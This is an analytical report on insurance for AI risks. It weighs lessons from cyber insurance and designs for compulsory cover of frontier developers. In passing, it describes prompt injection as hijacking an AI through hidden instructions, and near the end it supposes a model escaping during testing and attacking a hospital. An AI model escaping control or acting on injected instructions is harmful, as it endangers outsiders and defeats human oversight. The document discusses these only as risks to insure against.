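In June 2026, the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products. This approach suits AI losses because much of the exposure still spans cyber, professional, directors' and general liability cover, although dedicated AI policies are gaining ground (Snape, 2026, *Does AI need its own insurance market?*). CSIS lists Testudo, which compiles data on AI lawsuits, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) among the early specialists. AIUC audits AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1.

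Before offering cover, underwriters at Beazley ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. These answers are cheaper to collect than test results but easier to embellish, and CSIS says insurers generally cannot tell whether the controls a customer describes exist. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers could require audits, outside certification and incident reporting in their policy terms.

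According to CSIS, these specialist products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be ample for a company whose chatbot misquotes refund policies, but it would pay for at most a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

### What the developers themselves have

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. One of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Cover of $300 million would pay a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the newspaper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity, meaning capital they will commit to a risk, for companies that provide AI models. CSIS contrasts this with property insurance, where a single large company can buy billions of dollars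 of cover.

Anthropic's settlement shows that a developer may recover little from insurance. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, and CSIS describes the money as coming from the company's own balance sheet.

Anthropic could afford the whole settlement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand. The settlement is a little over 1% of that, and a $20 billion liability, the figure Trout used to test developers' finances in 2025, would be about 15%. But the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing power, so much of the cash already has a use. A $50 million policy hardly matters to a developer this rich. Insurance would be most useful for a loss large enough to threaten the company,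 but insurers are least willing to cover losses that large.

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, warns investors about such a loss. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing says that one insurer, or even the entire industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this is weak evidence about what insurers would do. The warning is consistent with Kalinich's view, though Kalinich's firm would earn money by arranging the cover.

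OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, insurance companies that they would own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. Suppose a developer puts $200 million into a captive, and the captive buys $100 million of reinsurance for losses above that amount. If a loss reached $300 million, the developer's group would bear the first $200 million and the reinsurer would pay the rest. The captive may make the developer save for accidents in advance, but it adds no outside money except the reinsurance.

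Developers also limit their losses through contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says that other model providers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where several providers promise to cover customers' losses from infringement claims. Promises to cover another party's losses are known as indemnities, and Sellers notes that Anthropic's prospectus discloses some that have no cap.

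Together, the caps and the new exclusions can leave a firm paying most of a claim itself. Suppose a clinic pays a developer $60,000 a year for a model that writes instructions for patients, and a wrong dose leads to a $2 million claim. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the clinic can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. If the clinic's liability insurer has added an AI exclusion, the clinic must pay the remaining $1.94 million. The patient never signed the developer's contract, so the cap does not stop the patient from suing the developer directly, though proving fault and cause would be difficult.

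CSIS reports that even big companies routinely accept clauses from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from.

### Why insurers sell so little

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and rated each as a minimal challenge, some challenge, or a violation of what traditional insurance requires.

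| Criterion | What insurers want | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses happen by chance, at a rate insurers can predict | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| **Maximum possible loss (violated)** | No single event can ruin the insurer | Faulty code or fraud could disrupt critical sectors |
| **Average loss (violated)** | The typical claim is moderate | Fines and misinformation can make claims very large |
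| Loss frequency | Claims are common enough to learn from | Little data so far, but enough claims likely in the medium term |
| **Information asymmetry (violated)** | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs, and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, which may shut out small firms |
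| Acceptable limits | Limits are high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits with society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and defines it clearly | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

CSIS gives two lists of the violated criteria, one including loss frequency and the other average loss. The second is right, because the Jia and colleagues summary says that maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry stand out. This matters for whether the market will fix itself, because new claims will end a shortage of claims but will not reduce the largest possible loss.

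Jia and colleagues call these verdicts subjective and open to debate. The one on average loss is probably the weakest of the three. To show how widely AI losses vary, CSIS lists 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for a deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes all four to systems confidently producing false content, but criminals made the Arup deepfake on purpose, and Anthropic's settlement was over copied books. An insurer could price these as four separate risks, each with a narrower range of losses.

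The evidence of information asymmetry is stronger. A mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers there, found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI and often could not tell whether a customer used it. The customer survey by Jia and colleagues suggests that adverse selection is a danger. Among 600 people who help buy insurance for businesses in six countries, those whose firms used generative AI most, or had suffered severe failures, were more willing to pay for cover.

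The rise in lawsuits is making insurers more cautious. Cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a very small base, according to Testudo. Wolfe Research counted about 800 consumer lawsuits involving AI against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. Recorded AI incidents grew by 55% over the same period, according to Stanford's AI Index. These counts cover different things, but lawsuits seem to be growing faster than incidents.

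Demand may also be weaker than it looks. More than 90% of respondents to a Geneva Association survey said their firms needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a firm that spends $100,000 a year on insurance, 10% is $10,000, or 0.04% of a $25 million limit, which is slightly below the bottom of the range Trout gives for ordinary cyber insurance. Some firms would pay more, but the survey does not show that many would pay what a cautious insurer would charge. In *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026), the head of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty says that businesses recognise the exposure, but that conversations about potential losses and budgets will be harder.

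### One faulty model, thousands of claims

The limits are low mainly because losses could be correlated. Many unrelated companies now use the same few models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, for hiring, lending, customer service and legal research. Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Ordinary software has already failed this way. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world at once.

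Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $500 million in a single event. If all its customers use the same model, it can sell 20 policies with $25 million limits, or 500 policies with $1 million limits. If customers are spread evenly across four models that fail independently, it can sell four times as many. Because there are only a handful of leading models, the insurer has to offer low limits or sell few policies.

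The insurer can do this calculation only if it knows which model each customer uses. Silent policies make that nearly impossible, because the insurer may not have asked. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risk. An insurer could therefore hold thousands of policies exposed to one model without knowing it. Excluding AI can be a reasonable way to cap this unknown total, even if most of the customers would have been safe to insure.

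CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental failure and argues that fixing it would make the others easier to repair. That seems right for pricing, and with better information, insurers would know how much of their business depends on each model. But that knowledge would not reduce the damage if the most popular model failed. Insurers usually pass such concentrated risks to reinsurers, but a reinsurer covers many insurers whose customers use the same models, so it would face their claims all at once.

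## Did cyber insurance make firms more secure?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data breaches and failed computer systems. It is the closest precedent for AI insurance because insurers started selling it with little claims data, the technology changed quickly, and its users relied on the same few suppliers. American officials hoped it would also make companies more secure. There is now more than a decade of evidence on whether it did.

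### What officials hoped for in 2012

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security hosted 60 insurers, risk managers, security experts, academics and officials to discuss what was holding back the cyber insurance market. According to the department's summary, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), the computer scientist Tyler Moore explained how a bigger market might improve security. Insurers would work out which security measures prevented losses and charge less to firms that adopted them, and firms could then weigh the cost of each measure against the saving on their premium. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that officials expected insurers to keep up with hackers better than regulators could, because insurers update their policies every year.

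Fire insurance was the model for cyber insurance. Jason Averill, a fire safety engineer at a government standards institute, told the workshop that national statistics recorded what first caught fire in each case. The patterns were stable from year to year, so insurers could predict losses and price their policies. But he explained why hacking might be different. Arson, the one kind of fire with an adversary behind it, made up about 7% of American fires, and most arsonists were unsophisticated juveniles who damaged one or two buildings. Hackers were usually skilled, kept changing their methods and could hit millions of computers.

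Other participants warned that insurers had good data only on breaches of personal information, which state laws required companies to disclose. Companies and insurers also had no agreed standards for comparing firms' security. Emily Freeman of the insurance broker Lockton said there was no single fix that insurers could reward.

### What goes into a premium

American insurers file their policies and rates with state regulators, so outsiders can see how they calculate prices. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected more than 180 of these filings from 2007 to 2017, including 96 rate schedules.

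The simplest rate schedules, which insurers aimed at small businesses, set one premium for every buyer, regardless of its security. One insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It divided that by 0.65, to leave 35% of the premium for profit, and charged $153.

Other insurers started with a base price for the customer's size and multiplied it by a series of factors. The examples below probably come from more than one insurer.

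| What the insurer considered | Lowest value | Highest value | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's assets (up to $100 million; up to $100 billion) | $5,000 | $45,000 | 9.0 |
| Policy limit ($1 million; $25 million) | × 1.00 | × 8.93 | 8.9 |
| Industry (accounting, for example; healthcare, for example) | × 0.85 | × 1.20 | 1.4 |
| One security factor, a written security policy | × 0.80 | × 1.20 | 1.5 |

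Suppose a company with $200 million in assets wants a $10 million limit. Its base price is $7,000 and the factor for the limit is 4.786, so it pays about $33,500 before other adjustments. The best security factor, 0.80, cuts this to $26,800, and the worst, 1.20, raises it to $40,200. Some insurers multiplied several such factors. If four of them each had this range, the riskiest customer would pay about five times as much as the safest.

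On paper, then, a premium could reward security quite strongly. But for the factor in the table, the insurer gave the best score to any company that said it had a written security policy and reviewed it every year. A company could therefore save thousands of dollars just by writing a policy and reviewing it annually.

Insurers also had little basis for the numbers they used to set premiums. One took its loss trend from ten years of claims against fiduciaries, such as pension trustees, who manage money for others. Another analysed its competitors' rates, which Romanosky and colleagues describe as "using someone else's guess."

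These filings show only how much security could change a price. Romanosky and colleagues left the study of actual premiums to later work, so the share of a typical premium that depends on security remains unknown. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, only the more sophisticated schedules used security answers. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers simply price by revenue and industry. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives a similar description but takes it from research published in 2019. Much of this evidence predates the ransomware losses that made insurers more demanding, so today's pricing may be less crude than it suggests.

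More recent evidence comes from cyber insurance application forms. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) compared 68 American, British and Australian forms from 2016 to 2023 with three widely used security standards. The forms averaged 26 security questions. Firewalls appeared on 84% of the forms, but 96% had nothing on recovering from an attack, as the main American framework defines recovery.

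Insurers mostly asked whether a control existed, and rarely whether it worked. Some questions could penalise a careful firm. For example, a company that updates its antivirus software every two weeks might answer no when asked whether it does so monthly. Adriko and Nurse found more questions about suppliers than in forms from 2008 to 2016, but were surprised by how little the forms had changed overall.

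Some insurers follow up the forms with interviews, audits or scans, but for small customers the form may be the whole assessment because the premium is too small to justify more. Woods (2019), in *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, also found a mismatch at nine British insurers between the security areas that underwriters thought important and those their forms covered in most detail.

### Did insured firms have fewer breaches?

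Seven years after the workshop, the department's economists looked for evidence that cyber insurance improved security. *Assessment of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2019), a draft from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, concludes that people often assume this effect but rarely cite evidence for it.

One reason is that serious incidents are rare at any one firm. Woods cites research that found yearly incident rates below 0.3% in most industries. At that rate, a trial of a security product that halved attacks would need more than 8,600 organisations to detect the effect. Few researchers could run a trial that large. A large insurer has enough customers, but it would need to know which safeguards each victim had in place, and insurers often haven't recorded this.

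*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, a 2025 study of Canadian businesses, comes closest to measuring the effect. Using a statistical method that picks out the few useful predictors from a long list, it found that firms with cyber insurance were 4.3 percentage points less likely to report an incident. The result was significant only at the 10% level, which means that up to one sample in ten would show a gap this large even if insurance made no difference.

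This is weak support for the 2012 hope. Insurers may have turned away badly protected firms, or careful firms may have been more likely to buy cover. The same model linked having women in more than 60% of security jobs to a reduction of 5.6 points, also significant only at the 10% level, and few people would take that as proof that the staffing mix caused the reduction. None of the individual protections in the model, such as anti-malware software or access controls, had a significant effect, so it is hard for an insurer to know which ones deserve a discount.

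Claims data can separate safer firms from riskier ones. Stransky's 2024 slides, *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk*, compared insurance losses with information that outsiders can collect about a company. Of 15,960 firms with exposed login details, 4.78% had an insured loss, compared with 1.87% of 1,977 firms without them. Firm size may explain some of the difference, since large firms have more logins to leak and more ways to suffer a loss. Still, an insurer could check for exposed login details without relying on a customer's answers, and set premiums accordingly. Nearly nine in ten of the firms had exposed login details, so pricing that risk could have improved security at many of them.

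Insurers also offer customers advice and security services. Talesh used interviews, observation and industry documents to study these services for a University of California Press book, and found that they were largely symbolic, reassuring customers and the public without improving data security much. Such research is better at explaining how a service works in practice than at measuring the number of breaches, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

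### The ransomware shock

Claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Trout reports that the industry's loss ratio was 32.4% in 2017 and rose sharply in 2020 and 2021.

Security Magazine cites the rating agency Fitch's estimate that total American cyber premiums grew by over 22% in 2020 to about $2.7 billion, which implies about $2.2 billion in 2019. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) puts the 2021 total at $4.6 billion. The two counts may cover slightly different things, but they suggest that most of the increase from 2019 to 2021 came in 2021, after the surge in claims was well under way.

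Trout blames the surge in ransomware claims on the shift to remote work during the pandemic, which probably explains some of it. But Schwarcz and Wolff say claims were already climbing in 2019. If so, the pandemic made an existing problem worse.

Insurers raised prices and also began to require safeguards before they would sell cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says they agreed on two: multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an intruder. ISACA's *Cyberinsurance Is Still Expensive*, written during the price spike, describes a company that had to prove it had good controls when it sought $30 million of cover. Some insurers also started scanning customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, often with help from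 cloud providers that already had access to much of the relevant information.

Insurers' ability to refuse cover is the best argument for insurance as a regulator. A company may ignore a 10% discount, but it will find a refusal much harder to ignore when its lenders or customers expect it to be insured. An insurer can also refuse cover without calculating exactly how much a safeguard reduces risk.

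It is less clear how much the requirements reduced attacks. Trout notes that loss ratios have returned to pre-pandemic levels, but higher prices alone can lower loss ratios. Suppose an insurer pays $70 in claims for every $100 of premium. If it doubles its prices and claims stay the same, its loss ratio falls from 70% to 35%, even though its customers are no more secure.

Insurers' leverage may also have weakened once competition returned. Assured (2025), a British broker that works with more than 40 insurers, said in November that they were widening cover to win business and that it had met no barriers to new policies or renewals. The lack of barriers may mean that almost all customers already had multi-factor authentication, or that insurers had stopped requiring it. Assured also makes money by arranging cover, so it has a reason to make cover sound easy to buy.

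Before the surge, competition had also led insurers to cut prices and the share of losses that customers bore. In a brokers' survey, nearly 89% of respondents said premiums had stayed flat or fallen in the first half of 2018. CISA concluded that premiums responded more to competition than to differences in customers' security. So insurers seem to be strictest just after they lose money, which is too late to protect the firms that ransomware has already hit.

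### Why Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to fail the same way

Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that if lawmakers make AI developers liable for harm, the developers will buy insurance. Their incentive to be careful will so depend largely on what insurers charge and require. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to set prices and requirements as badly for AI as they did for cyber risk.

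Insurers lacked data on many cyber incidents because American companies rarely had to report them, except for breaches of personal information, and most kept quiet to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. AI companies have the same motive, so the public mostly hears about failures that are impossible to hide or that end up in court. Some incidents may never be recorded as AI harms. If a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and the insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

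This reason applies less fully to AI than it did to hacking. Insurers can collect their own data by testing AI agents, as Trout and his co-authors propose, but they have no comparable way to test which company a criminal gang will choose next. A 2025 California law also requires large AI companies to report on risks and safeguards, and Schwarcz and Wolff support it because better data would help insurers as well as regulators.

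They also argue that the data insurers do collect goes out of date. Hackers adapt to defences, so last year's claims were a poor guide to this year's attacks. They concede that many AI harms are accidents with no adversary, which in theory should make them more predictable. They expect insurers to do reasonably well with self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent. For most other uses, they think the technology changes too quickly for the lack of an adversary to matter.

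AI is making cyber insurance harder to price. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which prompted warnings from security experts and regulators, is undermining the assumption that cyber losses are rare. If so, cyber insurers may soon be relying on attack rates from before hackers had such tools.

Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that insurers relied on questionnaires partly because large computer networks are hard to inspect, and partly because brokers and customers disliked intrusive checks and could take their business elsewhere. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. They think AI systems will be even harder to assess, and that few insurers employ people who could do it.

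Insurers also struggled to learn which safeguards worked, even after paying many claims. Lawyers hired to handle a breach sometimes kept investigators' findings out of writing, or away from the insurer, in case a plaintiff obtained them. Trout agrees and adds that some lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the hacked company itself. This may have helped the company defend itself in court while leaving its network just as weak.

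Insurers know even less about what works for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies lacked access controls for their AI systems. To act on this finding, an insurer would also need to know what share of the companies without a breach lacked the same controls. If that share were also 97%, the insurer couldn't use access controls to identify safer companies.

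Finally, cyber losses can be correlated because many customers depend on the same software and cloud providers. Insurers responded by excluding some catastrophes and limiting how much cover they sold, much as they are now doing with AI. Better pricing does less to fix this problem than any of the others that cyber and AI insurance share.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will help AI companies limit their legal liability without making their systems much safer. They want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests before harm occurs, though they acknowledge that regulators will face many of the same difficulties. They also warn against waiting. Congress did not pass a broad law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents until 2022, a decade after participants at the workshop asked for better data.

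### Trout's reply

Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price differences in safety between AI developers. But a government agency would find that hard too, and Trout thinks insurers can still be useful without solving the problem.

One defence of cyber insurance is that insurers priced their total losses well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, malicious software that spread around the world, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had allowed for large attacks.

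The comparison is weaker than it looks, because cyber insurers can't have paid most of the $3 billion. CISA reports $1.8 billion in American cyber premiums for 2017, so a loss ratio of 32.4% implies about $580 million in losses. Even if all of that had gone to NotPetya victims, at least four-fifths of the insured loss would have fallen on other kinds of policy, on other countries' insurers or in later years. The drug company Merck, for example, pursued a $1.4 billion NotPetya claim against its property insurers and settled in January 2024. By Trout's own standard, a loss ratio of 32.4% is also low enough to suggest overpricing.

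Trout has better evidence from the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex cyber policies. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5% of them paid out more than they earned in premiums. Even the worst hit rarely had loss ratios above about 130%, and they usually recovered within two years. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but according to early reports, premiums did not rise much afterwards. Trout notes that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped produce these results.

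Schwarcz and Wolff could accept all of this, since they say that pricing by size and industry may be good enough to keep insurers solvent. Trout says that accurate totals are little evidence that individual customers paid the right price. An insurer that charges every customer the average price can make a steady profit for decades without giving any of them a reason to improve their security.

The second part of Trout's reply matters more. An insurer that can't work out the right discount can still refuse to cover firms that lack certain safeguards, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hijacks an AI system by hiding instructions in material it reads.

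Requiring a safeguard would work best when most experts agree on it and it stays useful for years. Multi-factor authentication meets both conditions, but it is uncertain whether any current defence against prompt injection will. Customers can also adopt a required safeguard just to satisfy the insurer, especially if the insurer never checks how they set it up.

An insurer's threat to refuse cover also works only if the customer needs the policy. A start-up selling AI agents to banks may lose its contracts without insurance, so it will probably do what the insurer asks. The richest developers can do without a policy, which is one reason Trout wants to make catastrophe cover compulsory.

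Trout's third point is that crude prices still discourage excessive activity, because even an insurer that ignores a developer's precautions will charge more as the developer's business grows. Trout believes that competition is pushing AI companies to release products too quickly and too widely, and that even a rough charge for future disasters would slow them down.

The principle is sound, but the cyber rates suggest that the effect could be small. In the table above, a company with $100 billion in assets is a thousand times bigger than one with $100 million but pays only nine times as much for the same limit. Insurers told Trout that $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost at most $30 million a year, about 0.02% of the $131 billion that Anthropic reportedly has on hand. A bill that small would hardly affect when the company releases its next model. A charge per unit of use would follow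 activity more closely, but it would have to reflect losses far above $300 million to matter much to a company that large.

### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

The cyber comparison fits some AI customers much better than others, mainly because insurers can afford to spend more on checking some than others. Romanosky and colleagues put typical cyber premiums at $10,000 to $25,000. If an insurer spends a tenth of that on assessing a customer, it has $1,000 to $2,500, which buys perhaps a day or two of a security specialist's time. A questionnaire is a sensible choice on that budget, despite its known faults.

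An insurer covering an accounting firm's chatbot or a retailer's customer service agent will have a similar budget and will compete with other insurers for the same customer. CSIS notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify what customers told it. Without a cheap test that insurers can run themselves, the market for ordinary business users of AI will probably have the same problem. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that explicit AI cover will grow much as cyber cover did. That may happen, but cyber insurance grew without much evidence that it made its customers safer.

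For a frontier developer, by contrast, a tenth of an $18 million premium is $1.8 million a year, enough to pay several specialists to examine that one customer. Insuring a frontier developer would be more like insuring a nuclear plant. If a single insurer covered all the developers, it could demand inspections without worrying about losing customers to a less demanding competitor.

The insurer would still have to inspect systems that change every few months, with no settled list of safeguards that work. It would also have to find specialists, most of whom already work for the developers. Until the law requires insurance, a developer that finds the inspections too intrusive can go without it.

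## What would compulsory insurance for AI developers have to require?

Whether compulsory insurance would make AI safer depends on how much cover the law requires, which harms the policies must include, who can sell them, and what developers owe their victims in the first place.

### A developer with too little to lose

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. In Shavell's model, a firm that can pay in full minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of its precautions plus the expected harm. A firm whose assets, A, are smaller than the harm, H, can lose at most A, so it minimises x + p(x)A instead. It therefore counts only a fraction A/H of the expected harm that a precaution would prevent.

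Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, the developer has $1 billion, and it can choose among four levels of precaution:

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the accident | Precautions plus all expected harm | Precautions plus the developer's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $300 million | $30 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $110 million | **$20 million** |
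| Thorough | $40 million | 0.4% | **$80 million** | $44 million |
| Extreme | $80 million | 0.3% | $110 million | $83 million |

Moving from basic to thorough precautions would cost the developer $30 million a year and prevent $60 million of expected harm. Only $6 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer, so it keeps the basic ones, even though thorough precautions are best for society.

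The developer also has no reason to buy insurance. Full cover at a fair price would raise its yearly bill from $20 million to at least $80 million, and most of the extra money would protect other people. Trout therefore thinks judgment-proof firms will insure only if the law makes them.

The model leaves out future profits, which owners lose in bankruptcy along with their current assets. If the owners in the example expected $5 billion of future profits, they would have $6 billion to lose, and thorough precautions would become their cheapest choice. But a firm that expects to run out of money anyway has little future profit to protect. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which such a firm takes even less care than its assets alone would suggest. A firm that expects the government to rescue it also has less to lose.

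### What an insurer adds

Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy $10 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. If the insurer can observe precautions, it charges $100 million for a developer with basic precautions and $40 million for one with thorough precautions. The developer's total bill then matches the cost to society, so it chooses thorough precautions.

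If the insurer cannot observe precautions, it has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. The developer then gains nothing by spending on safety, so it takes no precautions, and the mandate raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 3%. The insurer expects this and charges $300 million.

A large premium discourages releases, as a flat levy does. Compulsory insurance with crude pricing can therefore stop some releases that do more harm than good, while making the remaining ones more dangerous.

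No insurer would sell $10 billion of cover to one developer, so a real mandate would set a lower limit. If the limit is $2 billion and the insurer observes precautions, the developer has $3 billion at stake, made up of the insured $2 billion, through its premium, and $1 billion of its own assets. It would still choose basic precautions, which would cost it $40 million in total, over thorough ones, which would cost it $52 million. In this example, the developer would choose thorough precautions only if the limit and its own assets together exceeded $5 billion. A developer that already has more than $5 billion in assets would take thorough precautions without any mandate.

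It also matters whether the policy pays before or after the developer's own money. If the policy pays from the first dollar and the insurer can't observe precautions, the developer has nothing at stake in any accident that costs less than the policy's limit. If the policy pays only after the developer has spent $1 billion of its own money, the developer always has that much to lose. Trout reports that Weil favours this design because it reduces moral hazard. But the developer could go bankrupt before the insurer paid anything.

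### Trout's test

Trout generalises this reasoning into a test. Even without insurance, firms have reasons to take too little care, which Trout calls distortions. Insurance adds another, moral hazard, so it reduces harm overall only if insurers correct more of the existing distortion than they create. In the example, expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $40 million if the insurer can see a firm's precautions, and rises to $300 million if it can't.

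The test can favour insurance even for developers rich enough to pay damages, because being judgment-proof is only one distortion. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it helps explain why Trout looks elsewhere for the industry's main problems.

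Safety research has large upfront costs and competitors can copy the results, so each developer has a reason to leave it to the others. An insurer that covered all of them would save money on claims whichever developer used the research. Developers also share a reputation, because a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. Finally, the developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and an insurer that makes the same mistake loses its own money.

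Insurers can do less about the race for market share. Trout concedes that if insurers only charged fair premiums, the race would continue, because each developer would face the same trade-off between speed and safety. Insurers would have to do more than set prices, for example by funding research or refusing to cover developers that lack certain safeguards. Even then, Trout expects them to guarantee only a minimum level of safety.

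Insurance also has less potential to help when the victims are customers. If a chatbot keeps inventing facts, customers will leave, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. If a model escapes during testing and attacks a hospital unconnected to them, customers have much less reason to leave. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with rare, large accidents that harm outsiders.

### The car-insurance model

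Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against the harm they cause to others. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes a similar requirement for frontier AI developers.

Weil offers compulsory insurance as an alternative to plans for independent verification organisations. These private bodies would hold government licences and certify developers as safe. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has started a pilot programme with up to five such organisations. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, and could take their business to the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis.

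An insurer that is too lenient pays more in claims. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose ratings include how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Trout adds that three large insurers represent about 80% of the market, so they can coordinate far more easily than millions of drivers could. Car insurers also tested how well cars withstood crashes long before the federal safety agency did, and they lobbied for mandatory airbags.

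The evidence on drivers is more mixed. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer still. This is the best case for an insurer that can observe care. But Trout also cites Cohen and Dehejia, who found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Both findings fit the model, since most insurers see little of how each customer drives.

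A frontier AI developer's insurer would also lack the data that car insurers get from millions of crashes a year. Weil replies that the insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe, only to set a price at which it is willing to provide cover. It could base the premium on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer releases a model, and charge more when a system is hard to evaluate. Developers would then pay lower premiums if they made their systems easier to evaluate.

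This proposal is in some tension with an earlier argument against taxing AI risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a response to a draft report on AI policy in California, reject such a tax because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but an insurer would have to estimate the same risk. The main difference is that an insurer loses money when its estimate is too low, so it has a stronger reason than a tax authority to keep improving the estimate, though this doesn't make its first estimate any better.

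Weil also answers the objection that AI changes too fast for insurance. Policies would last a year and cover the developer rather than a particular model. A major training run, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) or the appearance of unexpected capabilities would make the insurer reassess the risk and the price. Workers' compensation insurers already make a similar adjustment, estimating an employer's payroll at the start of the year and correcting the premium at the end. But payroll is easier to check than the danger of a new model, so the developer's insurer would need the right to test the model.

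### A broad mandate and a narrow one

The car-insurance model doesn't settle how much cover to require or who should provide it. Trout compares two designs, one likely to achieve little and one that could work:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must insure** | Many developers and the businesses that deploy their models | A few frontier developers |
| **Harms covered** | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes only |
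| **Policy limit** | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| **Exclusions** | Insurers can add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure; for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; or for harms from the widespread use of AI agents |
| **Who can provide the cover** | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no captive that insures only its parent |

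Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain customers if the law required AI firms to buy insurance. This is a possible conflict of interest, although other organisations funded the research and the narrow mandate would cover only a handful of companies.

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects specialist insurers to compete for customers. Few customers would be large enough to justify close inspection, so insurers would mostly wait for claims, as they usually do in a new market. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes, as most existing policies do. The main benefit would be clarity, because insurers would probably move AI losses from general policies into separate ones.

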